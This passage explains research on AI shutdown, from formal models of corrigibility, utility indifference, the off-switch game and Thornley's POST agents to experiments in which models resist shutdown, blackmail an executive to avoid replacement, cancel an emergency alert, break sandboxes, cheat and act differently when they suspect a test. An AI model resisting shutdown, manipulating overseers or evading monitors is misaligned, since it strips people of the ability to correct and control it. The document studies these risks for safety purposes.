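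Proofs about particular systems can still be very hard to find. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, simple abstract computers that write more symbols before stopping than any others with the same number of internal states. No general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size, though people can settle one size at a time. The best candidate with five states dated from 1989 and was still unproven in 2021. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved in 2024, 35 years after the candidate was found, that it was a busy beaver. That machine has only five states, while a frontier model has many billions of weights.

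Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem and propose that engineers build systems only from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. For example, a standard neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output, so it always stops. Since its input also has a fixed size, someone could check every possible input in theory, but not in practice. An input of 100 bits, about a dozen letters, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years.

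A less demanding method is to screen each output as the model produces it. A second program, the judge, lets acceptable outputs through and replaces the others with a harmless default, so the combined system never produces anything the judge would reject. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge. It would have to detect harm in outputs such as a chemical recipe that no human expert fully understood.

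Melo and colleagues also recommend forcing programs to stop after a fixed number of steps. Chatbots already have such a limit on each answer, but an agent runs the model in a loop, which may never end unless the loop has a limit too. With an overall limit, the agent always stops, and questions about its behaviour become decidable, though not necessarily in a practical amount of time. As they concede, this does not make the agent aligned. It could do harm before it reached the limit, and a counter on one machine would not stop a copy on another.

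Yampolskiy agrees with safety researchers that, in theory, they can design a particular AI for safety and need not deal with an arbitrary one, but he doubts they will build the first general AI. He wrote in 2020 that a top machine-learning conference might attract 10,000 people, and a safety workshop at the same event up to 100, or about 1%. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, they would have only about a 9% chance of building it first. He concluded that there was a 91% chance of having to deal with an arbitrary AI.

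Those percentages deserve little weight. Workshop attendance is a poor guide to who builds frontier models, and an AI whose makers ignored safety is still a particular system rather than a random draw from all possible programs. His remarks in the 2026 interview are more persuasive. He said that developers train a model and then have to study it like a newly discovered animal. So even developers who care about safety end up with a system that nobody designed to allow proofs about it.

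The theorems therefore do not show that people cannot control a superintelligence. The obstacles to proving a frontier model safe are more practical. Nobody has a precise definition of harm, and nobody understands the trained network well enough to prove much about it. CSER accepts that complex programs can have unforeseen consequences, and calls this a great potential source of risk. These obstacles are severe, but unlike a mathematical impossibility, they could be reduced by research.

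### How small failure rates add up

Alfonseca and colleagues expect that, at best, people will have to accept an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. Yampolskiy thinks this would not be enough. "If it makes one mistake, it could be the last one," he told his interviewers in The Singju Post. He compares safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it could never make a mistake.

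Elementary probability gives this idea a number. If each decision has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and the decisions are independent, then over n decisions:

probability of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of failure is one in a million per decision, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% after 100,000 decisions, 63% after a million and 99.995% after ten million. Keeping that risk to 1% over a trillion decisions would require a failure rate of about one in 100 trillion.

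That failures are independent is a strong assumption, because copies of the same model share the same flaws. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that a model has a hidden flaw that makes it fail in one decision out of a hundred, and that without the flaw it never fails. The average failure rate is still one in a million, but the chance of any failure in a million decisions falls from 63% to about 0.01%. But if the flaw is there, many copies will fail at around the same time, which would be much harder to survive than a single failure.

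Failure rates can also fall as people learn from near misses. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a year, with a failure rate that starts at one in 100 million and halves every year. The expected number of failures is 0.01 in the first year and 0.02 over all future time, so the chance that the system ever fails is about 2%. Eventual failure is certain only if the rate does not fall fast enough. People could also recover from many failures. If only one in a thousand were fatal to humanity, the 63% chance of a failure would become a 0.1% chance of a fatal one.

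All these corrections treat failures as accidents. A superintelligence working against people could keep searching its safeguards for a weakness until it found one, so a failure rate from earlier tests would reveal very little. Yampolskiy argues that every security system eventually fails, and that people securing a general AI would have to close an unlimited number of holes, while an attacker needs only one. The repeated-failure argument is therefore much stronger for a hostile system than for one that makes occasional mistakes. Whether to expect a superintelligence to be hostile depends on the arguments about training and goals.

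### Why a switch would have to act first

An off-switch is also a safeguard, so Yampolskiy's argument applies to it too. In the 2020 paper he wrote that instrumental convergence might lead an advanced AI to prevent people from switching it off. He thought researchers' proposed remedies might work on AI below human level but probably not on a superintelligence. In Info-Tech Research Group's video interview *Roman Yampolskiy*, he said that whenever he gives an interview, someone comments that people could just unplug the machine. He answered that a superintelligence would run in many places, have backups and be smarter than the people trying to stop it.

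Yampolskiy limits this claim to superintelligence. In April 2026 he said that AI is a tool people can shut down or modify until it reaches superhuman levels, and that doing so then becomes "a lot harder". This is a weaker claim than impossibility, but it has much the same practical consequence. If he is right, nobody can count on an off-switch once a superintelligence exists, so people would have to use it before then.

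People might not know how long they had to use an off-switch. Yampolskiy told Info-Tech Research Group that he suspects the danger would arise during a training run, when a system crosses the threshold from tool to superintelligent agent. If he is right, a switch that only withdrew finished products would come too late. An effective switch would have to stop training well before the threshold. Alfonseca and colleagues add that, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide whether a machine is superintelligent. Tests of a particular model can still provide evidence, but Yampolskiy says models already learn to detect tests and behave differently during them.

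His view also affects how long a halt would have to last. If safe methods exist, as MIRI thinks, a halt could end when researchers find them. If none exist, the ban on superintelligence would have to be permanent, or at least last until somebody showed Yampolskiy was wrong. He accepts that his proofs or arguments might contain a mistake.

Yampolskiy also does not want safety research to stop in the meantime. He wrote in 2020 that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, which is hard to reconcile with his statement that there is no partial safety. Tamlyn Hunt, who argued for a global pause in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, reports that Yampolskiy thought safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%.

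### Bans and narrow AI

Yampolskiy's main policy advice is not to build general superintelligence at all. In 2020 he wrote that whatever path people choose should have an "undo" button, and that they should consider limited moratoriums and partial bans. In 2026 he said that a general law, such as one simply making it illegal to kill humanity, would not help. He said governments would need to ban specific deployments, but doubted they were willing to.

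Yampolskiy sees no technical way to switch off a superintelligence, so he puts his hope in governance and self-interest. Each company wants the most advanced model, but all of them would lose if one built a superintelligence that nobody controlled. He therefore wants outside pressure to make them all stop at the same time. He also thinks the United States and China could reach an agreement, because the Chinese Communist Party does not want to lose control either. This is a guess about Chinese politics. He is less hopeful about the nearest precedent, nuclear treaties, which he argues failed because more countries acquired nuclear weapons.

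Yampolskiy recommends narrow AI instead of general systems. Developers build narrow AI for one purpose and train it only on relevant data, such as scans for detecting breast cancer. His favourite example is protein folding, an important problem in biology that a specialised system solved, winning its makers a Nobel Prize. He believes narrow systems could provide most of the economic and medical benefits. They should also be easier to make safe, because a system with a finite set of choices has a finite set of possible mistakes, which people could in theory guard against.

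Yampolskiy admits that the boundary between narrow and general systems is fuzzy. A sufficiently advanced narrow system might develop more general abilities, or somebody might quickly adapt it for other uses. Developers also have a strong commercial incentive to build general systems, which he says attract so much investment because they promise free labour worth around $10 trillion a year. A ban would need a legal definition of "narrow" that developers with that incentive could not get around.

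## Mathematical models of whether a machine would accept being switched off

Yampolskiy expects a superintelligence to stop people from switching it off. Other researchers have tried to work out whether developers could build a capable machine that would accept being switched off. Their models concern a kill switch on a single system and reduce the machine to a set of preferences, a few possible actions and a button. In the technical sense used here, a machine prefers one outcome to another if it reliably chooses the first over the second.

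### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. Such a system also does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports that they are broken, and any new systems it builds are corrigible too.

They then studied a small part of this, which they called the shutdown problem. The task is to write a goal that makes an agent shut down when someone presses its off-button, without ever trying to prevent or cause the press. The agent should build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise do its job well.

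The obvious approach is to reward the agent for its normal work until someone presses the button, and for shutting down after that. But it is hard to decide how large the reward for shutting down should be. Suppose the agent earns 10 points for its normal work and c points for shutting down after a press, and expects a 50% chance of a press. It could cut that chance to 10% by misleading its programmers, but it would lose one point of normal work.

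leave the button alone: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c = 5 + 0.5c

mislead the programmers: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c = 8.1 + 0.1c

The agent gains by misleading them whenever c is below 7.75. If it could instead raise the chance of a press to 90% for the same number of points, it would gain by doing so whenever c is above 10.25. It leaves the button alone only when c is between these values, and this range shrinks as manipulation takes fewer points. If manipulation takes a tenth of a point, the range runs from 9.775 to 10.025.

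Soares and colleagues proved that a reward for shutdown can always be too low or too high in this way. Too high a reward is dangerous because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do harm to make people press it. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson nevertheless propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that it does useful work only as a means to that end. They argue that if such an AI escaped human control, it would switch itself off rather than harm anyone. They consider the risk of manipulation less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

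### Utility indifference

No fixed reward would stay right for long. An agent that won the lottery could achieve more through its normal work than before, so it would have a new reason to avoid shutdown. Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong devised, keeps adjusting the reward so that the agent always expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. It adds a correction to the shutdown reward:

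correction = expected score if nobody presses − expected score for shutting down after a press

If normal work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 4, the correction is 6. If the lottery win raises the value of normal work to 50, the correction rises to 46. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the aim as an AI that wants to keep its switch working but does not want to prevent or cause its use.

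Soares and colleagues proved that an agent with this correction shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not give up even a little utility to change the chance of a press. But until someone presses the button, the agent plans as if nobody ever will, which causes problems.

Suppose the agent runs a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. It would not delay the project even slightly to make the machines stop on command, because that feature is useful only if someone presses the button. This is a serious flaw in a system that can write and launch other programs, since the off-button would work only on the original system.

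The agent may also try to "manage the news". Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score from just watching is 5. It could build a small arm that presses its off-button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected score if nobody presses it would be 10, and the correction would give the agent 10 points on tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. A more capable agent that could not reach its button might commit itself to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button.

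Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might solve the coin problem, but they found the problem of successors harder. They also noted that "shut down" is hard to define for an agent in the middle of a task. If it is controlling a crane, stopping at once could endanger people nearby. They concluded in 2015 that the shutdown problem was still unsolved.

### The off-switch game

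*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for a way to give a machine a positive reason to leave its switch alone. The robot in its model tries to do what a particular person wants, but is unsure what that is. If the person reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the robot was about to do something unwelcome. Stuart Russell, a co-author, has explained the usual reason for resisting shutdown by saying that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", but a robot no longer has that reason if it concludes that nobody wants the coffee.

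In the game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that the person knows which.

act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

switch itself off: 0

defer to a faultless person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

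Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a faultless person is never worse than the alternatives, because the person allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad. Deferring is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth less:

defer: 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

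A robot this unsure does better by deferring to the person than by switching itself off, as long as the person errs less than about 43% of the time.

Now suppose the robot is 95% confident that the action is good. Acting at once is worth 8.5, and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so the robot defers only if the person errs less than about 9.5% of the time. At 99% confidence, the limit falls to about 2%. A robot that is certain the action is good will override anyone who has any chance of being wrong.

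### When the machine is surer than its overseers

Sometimes a machine should override people. If it has good reason to be confident that an order is mistaken, ignoring the order can serve people better by their own values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

However, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes explicit that the robot acts on its own estimate of the odds. That estimate may be wrong. Suppose the robot is 95% confident that an action is good, but such actions are good only 60% of the time, and its overseer errs 15% of the time. The robot values deferring at about 7.9 and acting at 8.5, so it acts. At the true odds, acting is worth −2 and deferring is worth 3.9.

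An overseer who cannot follow the machine's reasoning would struggle to tell whether its confidence is justified. A superintelligence would probably be more certain than people about many things, and would expect them to often misjudge plans they did not understand. In this model, it would therefore have the least reason to defer when people most needed the switch. The incentive to defer is more dependable in a system about as capable as its overseers.

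Developers cannot solve the off-switch problem by making the machine doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that doubts more than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also assumed that the robot could learn what the person wants only from the person's choice of whether to switch it off. If it had another source, such as the person's emails, it might disable the switch, read them and decide for itself.

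Ryan Carey raised a further objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general approach behind the off-switch game, a machine pursues a person's goal while still learning what that goal is. Carey pointed out that the incentive to accept shutdown depends on the developers having specified the machine's beliefs correctly. Suppose a programming error leaves out the −20 case, and the robot therefore gives it a probability of zero. The robot then values acting at 10 and deferring at 10 − 10e, so it overrides anyone who might err. Evidence cannot correct this, because a probability of zero stays at zero after any number of updates. If the person reached for the switch, the robot would conclude that the person had made a mistake.

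Soares and colleagues had anticipated this problem with an example. Suppose developers tell an AI to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them, expecting that they can always correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The AI might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. It would be uncertain about what satisfies people, but not about whether satisfaction was the right goal. Carey wanted systems that would obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified component works properly.

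### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has shown that the difficulty extends well beyond these designs. Thornley's 2024 paper *The Shutdown Problem* proves three theorems about agents that meet some fairly ordinary conditions, such as planning at least one step ahead and preferring better odds of a preferred outcome.

According to one theorem, an agent will try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

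Another theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually have such a preference. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Thornley's example is an agent that prefers to discover more facts. If it could discover zero to five facts before an early shutdown, and zero to five before a late one, there are 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one. The agent can be indifferent between the two outcomes in at most six of these pairs, so in at least 30 it has a reason to hasten or delay shutdown.

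The remaining theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to control the shutdown button. For example, an agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today would also give up today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering tomorrow's 101. This is a problem for developers, because an agent needs patience to be very useful on a long project.

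Developers could try to train an agent to be averse to tampering with its shutdown button. Thornley doubts this would be reliable, because the agent might learn to avoid only the methods its trainers penalised. It could still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent from tampering when it had an unusually large amount to gain.

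### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's own solution is to give up complete preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is roughly the agent's whole life up to shutdown. A POST agent that makes paperclips would prefer an hour that produced ten to an hour that produced five, but it would have no preference between an hour that produced five and a day that produced a thousand.

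Having no preference between two things is different from valuing them equally. If a machine valued them equally, adding a single paperclip to one would make it prefer that one. Thornley compares having no preference to choosing ice cream. Someone might pick at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always take the mint with chips over plain mint. These choices are ordinary, but no set of numerical scores fits them.

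Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, a POST agent would never accept worse results in order to change when it shuts down. Suppose such an agent has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, after which its work would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, after which its work would score 9. It could raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75%, but it wouldn't, because the effort would lower the scores to 1 and 7.

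do nothing: 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 9 = 5.1

delay shutdown: 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.5

An agent that maximised its expected score would do worse work to delay shutdown, but a POST agent would refuse because its work would be worse whenever shutdown came. This approach is attractive because it does not depend on the agent's other goals. Even an agent that cared only about paperclips would leave the button alone, so POST could protect people if developers failed to give an AI the right values.

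Incomplete preferences can lead an agent through a series of trades in which it pays for something it could have had for free, so the agent might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that it could avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it.

Developers train a POST agent by having it repeat a task many times, hiding its earlier choices from it, and reducing its reward when it keeps choosing the same length of life. Its best strategy is then to pick a length at random and do as well as possible within that time. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) found that this worked for very simple agents collecting coins on a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the method to larger neural networks, including language models, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026). They later found that the order of the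 answer options had partly caused some of their language-model results, and reported new experiments in October 2026.

The new experiments used four language models with roughly 8 to 20 billion weights. In training scenarios, each model chose when it would shut down and how well it would work. The main test then let each model give something up to delay shutdown, as in the example above. A second test did the same with a smaller gain in expected score. The table, with data from *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, gives the percentage of answers in which each model made that sacrifice.

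| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, POST training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, POST training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87 | 68 | 71 | 45 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98 | 93 | 91 | 73 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86 | 66 | 76 | 48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 75 | 93 | 71 |

A model that fully met Thornley's condition would score zero. The training moved all four models in the right direction, but on the main test they still gave something up to delay shutdown in about two-thirds of their answers or more. The change was more than added randomness, since the POST models still chose to change the shutdown time at least 95% of the time when doing so improved the work at one length without making it worse at the other. The models made these choices in written scenarios and could not actually delay shutdown.

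According to the discussion published with *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, POST alone also does not stop an agent from creating helpers that resist shutdown. But exact copies would share the agent's neutrality, and the agent would not give anything up to hide its helpers, so people would have a good chance of noticing them.

### Thorstad's criticisms

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that Thornley's theorem about tampering leaves out what happens when people ask an agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something foul on a walk than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI might stop when asked because it takes the request as a sign that carrying on would be dangerous, or because it cares about respecting people's wishes.

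An AI that treats a request to switch off as a warning is reasoning as in the off-switch game, so it could still ignore people if it is overconfident or has a badly specified belief. An AI that cares about people's wishes would be safer, but only if its training had already partly succeeded. Thorstad thinks a modest success would be enough to prevent catastrophe, and notes that his dog does not always do what he wants but will not eat him. The comparison may not apply to AI, because dogs have been bred for thousands of years to get on with people.

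Thorstad also objects that POST makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button for more time and collect 100. An ordinary agent presses the button, but a POST agent picks a length at random and so averages about 50 coins. The loss grows without limit as the longer run becomes more valuable.

Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful in practice, but Cullen and colleagues have not tested this yet. They measured how well an agent did given the length it had chosen, which leaves out the loss that concerns Thorstad. By that measure, POST agents did 11% to 17% better than ordinary ones on new grids, perhaps because random choices kept them from memorising the training grids.

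### From the models to trained systems

In most of these models, a theorist writes down the machine's preferences and beliefs. Developers of a frontier AI system cannot do this, because they have no setting for how certain it should be and cannot look up how often it expects its overseers to be wrong. The theorems show what an agent with given preferences would do, but not whether training will produce those preferences.

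Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to close this gap in 2023, in work that Thorstad discusses. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the agent's behaviour there. In an unfamiliar situation, most such goals can favour avoiding shutdown, for much the same reason as in the power-seeking theorems. The objection to counting possible goals applies here too. Thorstad adds that trained systems carry what they learn into new settings, so a model that has learned to honour shutdown requests may still honour them. He agrees that developers could improve safety by including more such requests in training.

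A flaw in one of these designs is stronger evidence about real systems than a proof that a design is safe. Even a real agent built exactly to the utility indifference specification would have no reason to make its successors obey the button. Thornley's proof applies to a real agent only if training produces the preferences the proof assumes, and training produced them only partly in Cullen and colleagues' language models.

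Based on these models, researchers can also test whether a trained system still accepts shutdown when it is confident that its overseers are wrong, when stopping would ruin a long task, and when it has started other programs. Some of these tests can use realistic work, since *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes how to turn recorded runs of AI agents into shutdown tests.

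## Experiments on whether AI models resist shutdown

The best-known direct tests of whether trained models resist shutdown come from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In 2025 it showed that agents built on language models sometimes resist shutdown in virtual environments.

### Palisade's maths test

In more than 100,000 trials, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, a message announced that the next request would trigger a shutdown. A model that accepted the shutdown would make the request and stop with the list unfinished. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it got round the shutdown and answered further problems.

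Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow shutdown. Thorstad does not find this surprising, since the models had been told to complete a task and had no reason to think that shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He finds it more surprising that an explicit instruction did not always work. When the user's message told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. With a clearer instruction, which covered the case where shutdown would interfere with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over any other instruction.

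Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives different figures for Grok 4, reporting that stricter prompting raised its resistance from 93% to 97%. The position of the instruction may explain the difference. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message, and Palisade found that models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

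The shutdown mechanism in this test was software that the model could access and alter. Unplugging the computer would have stopped all thirteen models, so the results have little bearing on whether a company can turn off its own servers. They matter more for agents with wide access to computers, possibly including the computers meant to stop them.

In February 2026 Palisade demonstrated the same resistance to shutdown in a robot controlled by a language model. Resistance was again less common when the model was explicitly told to allow shutdown, but it still occurred in simulated trials.

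### Blackmail under threat of replacement

Aengus Lynch and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested how far a model would go to avoid replacement. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), they gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day and was having an affair. The company's new direction also conflicted with the model's assigned goal.

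In a simulated test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal an executive's affair in 96% of runs to avoid being replaced. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Some models resorted to blackmail even when they faced replacement but their goals did not conflict with the company's. In a more extreme scenario, most models cancelled an emergency alert, leaving the executive to die. Instructions forbidding such harm made it less common but did not eliminate it.

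These rates are high partly because Lynch and colleagues placed the threat and the compromising secret close together and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. They acknowledged this, and knew of no case in which a model had behaved this way in real use. The study shows that ordinary safety training had not ruled out blackmail, but we can't use it to estimate how often an AI office assistant would try it, because this combination of threat, secret and deadline is rare in real offices.

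### The dispute over ambiguous instructions

A model that gets round a shutdown may simply be trying to finish its work. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* tested this explanation with a modified version of Palisade's maths test, starting with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In this version the model had to submit all its answers at the end, so an early shutdown would also waste the work it had already done.

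The table, with data from Google DeepMind, gives the percentage of runs in which Gemini complied at once. Each version had 1,000 runs.

| Version of the test | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7 |
| Advance instruction to comply with shutdown | 84 |
| Shutdown has priority over all other instructions | 100 |
| The same, and a newer model will replace the wiped one | 100 |
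| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100 |

Google DeepMind counted any action except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, so a model that tried to hand in its answers early also failed. Gemini's 7% pass rate therefore does not mean that it sabotaged the other 93% of runs. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful interference.

Gemini's written reasoning supports the ambiguity explanation. When it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its reasoning consistently mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those runs, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared Gemini to an escape room player who hears that picking up the key will end the game early and takes the announcement for another puzzle.

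With the clearest instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. The threat of replacement made no difference, although a strong drive for self-preservation should have been most visible under that threat. Google DeepMind concluded that the test provided little evidence of such a drive and more evidence that conflicting instructions could lead to accidents.

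Palisade had meanwhile published a follow-up in which clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not end it. Live Science reported that Palisade accepted that ambiguity and survival behaviour might play a part, but wrote that these "can't be the whole explanation". Google DeepMind then tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own version of the test and found that they worked less well than its own prompts. Both teams therefore agree that small changes in wording have large effects. Google DeepMind also accepts that the models could have a mild preference for staying on that the results don't show, and does not claim that its instructions would work elsewhere.

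A perfect score over 1,000 runs still leaves room for rare failures. If the true failure rate were 0.3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures:

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At that rate, models that faced the same conflict a million times would fail to comply about 3,000 times.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that the model still recognises that shutdown would stop it from completing its goal, which is the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, and for now gives explicit instructions more weight. The commenter argued that developers can forbid unwelcome sub-goals one at a time in the prompt but will not think of them all. Another participant replied that a goal a user sets for one session is much less dangerous than a goal a model carries from one session to the next, and that developers have a usable safeguard if they can give an AI a task and add that shutdown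 always comes first.

Google DeepMind has the stronger argument about self-preservation in these models, because a drive cannot be very strong if a clearly worded order removes it. But MIRI's argument requires only that an AI treat shutdown as an obstacle to its task, and Gemini's reasoning did describe it as one. A better test would train a goal into the model and then ask it to stop, so that researchers could not resolve the conflict by rewording the task. A commenter suggested this test, and one of the Google DeepMind researchers expected it to produce stronger resistance.

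Google DeepMind researchers have since reported that, in other tests, scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, and that companies almost never use such language in practice (Fortune, 2026). However, a team from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found models protecting other models from shutdown, and team member Dawn Song told Fortune that its prompts contained no such emphasis. In some runs, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model with which it had previously had good interactions. The goal of finishing an assigned task does not obviously explain this behavior, though the models may still have misread what the researchers wanted.

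### Sandbox tests and simulated attacks in 2026

By late 2026, developers and governments were testing for other behaviour besides resistance to a shutdown message. One common test places an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and checks whether it stays inside. This matters for shutdown because an agent that uses access nobody gave it may end up running, or leave programs running, where its operators are not looking.

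Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. This behavior is very different from resisting shutdown, and an agent may do it simply to finish its task. Still, the drop from 39% to 3.1% is large, and it happened as the models became more capable.

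Other results from the same autumn showed worse behaviour. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. In July, the institute had also found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. There is therefore no general trend towards better behaviour across developers and tests.

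Developers now publish an overall judgement of risk alongside such results. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, a report on their abilities and safety tests. It attributed the change to recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The rating remained "low" for Mythos 5.2, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). These ratings combine test results with a good deal of judgement, including about what the tests may have missed.

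### When a model suspects a test

UK AISI also tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, this version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. It was not necessarily convinced that it was being tested. But if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its results will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use.

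The observed rate of bad behaviour is an average over two kinds of run. If the model suspects a test in a share s of runs, and misbehaves at rate a in those runs and at rate b in the others, then:

observed rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose, for illustration, that the 96% figure also applied to Anthropic's sandbox test, where the model broke the rules in 3.1% of runs. If suspicion made no difference, the model would break the rules in 3.1% of runs whether or not it suspected a test. If it never broke them while suspecting a test, it would have to break them in 77.5% of the remaining runs, because 0.04 × 0.775 = 0.031. Both cases fit the observed rate. The 77.5% figure is not an estimate of how Mythos 5.2 behaves in use, because it assumes an extreme case and combines figures from different tests.

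In 2025, Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This difference does not prove that the belief caused the behaviour, since the same details of a run might have affected both.

Changing only what the model is told gives better evidence. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The test gave the model an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a few days and used only one environment,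 and its author called it very tentative. If suspicion of a test also reduced the sandbox rate about fivefold, the rate without that suspicion would be around 15%, still well below Mythos 5's 39%.

Anthropic measures a model's awareness of being tested by examining its internal activity as well as its words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that the system card hardly estimates how the awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction. A model might become more careful in a test, or it might take a risk because it believes nobody real can be hurt. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation of its assessment that awareness may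 be more common than the company believes.

Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about how to interpret the improvement in newer models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. Both explanations may be right, since training that discourages bad behaviour in tests can also teach a model to recognise tests.

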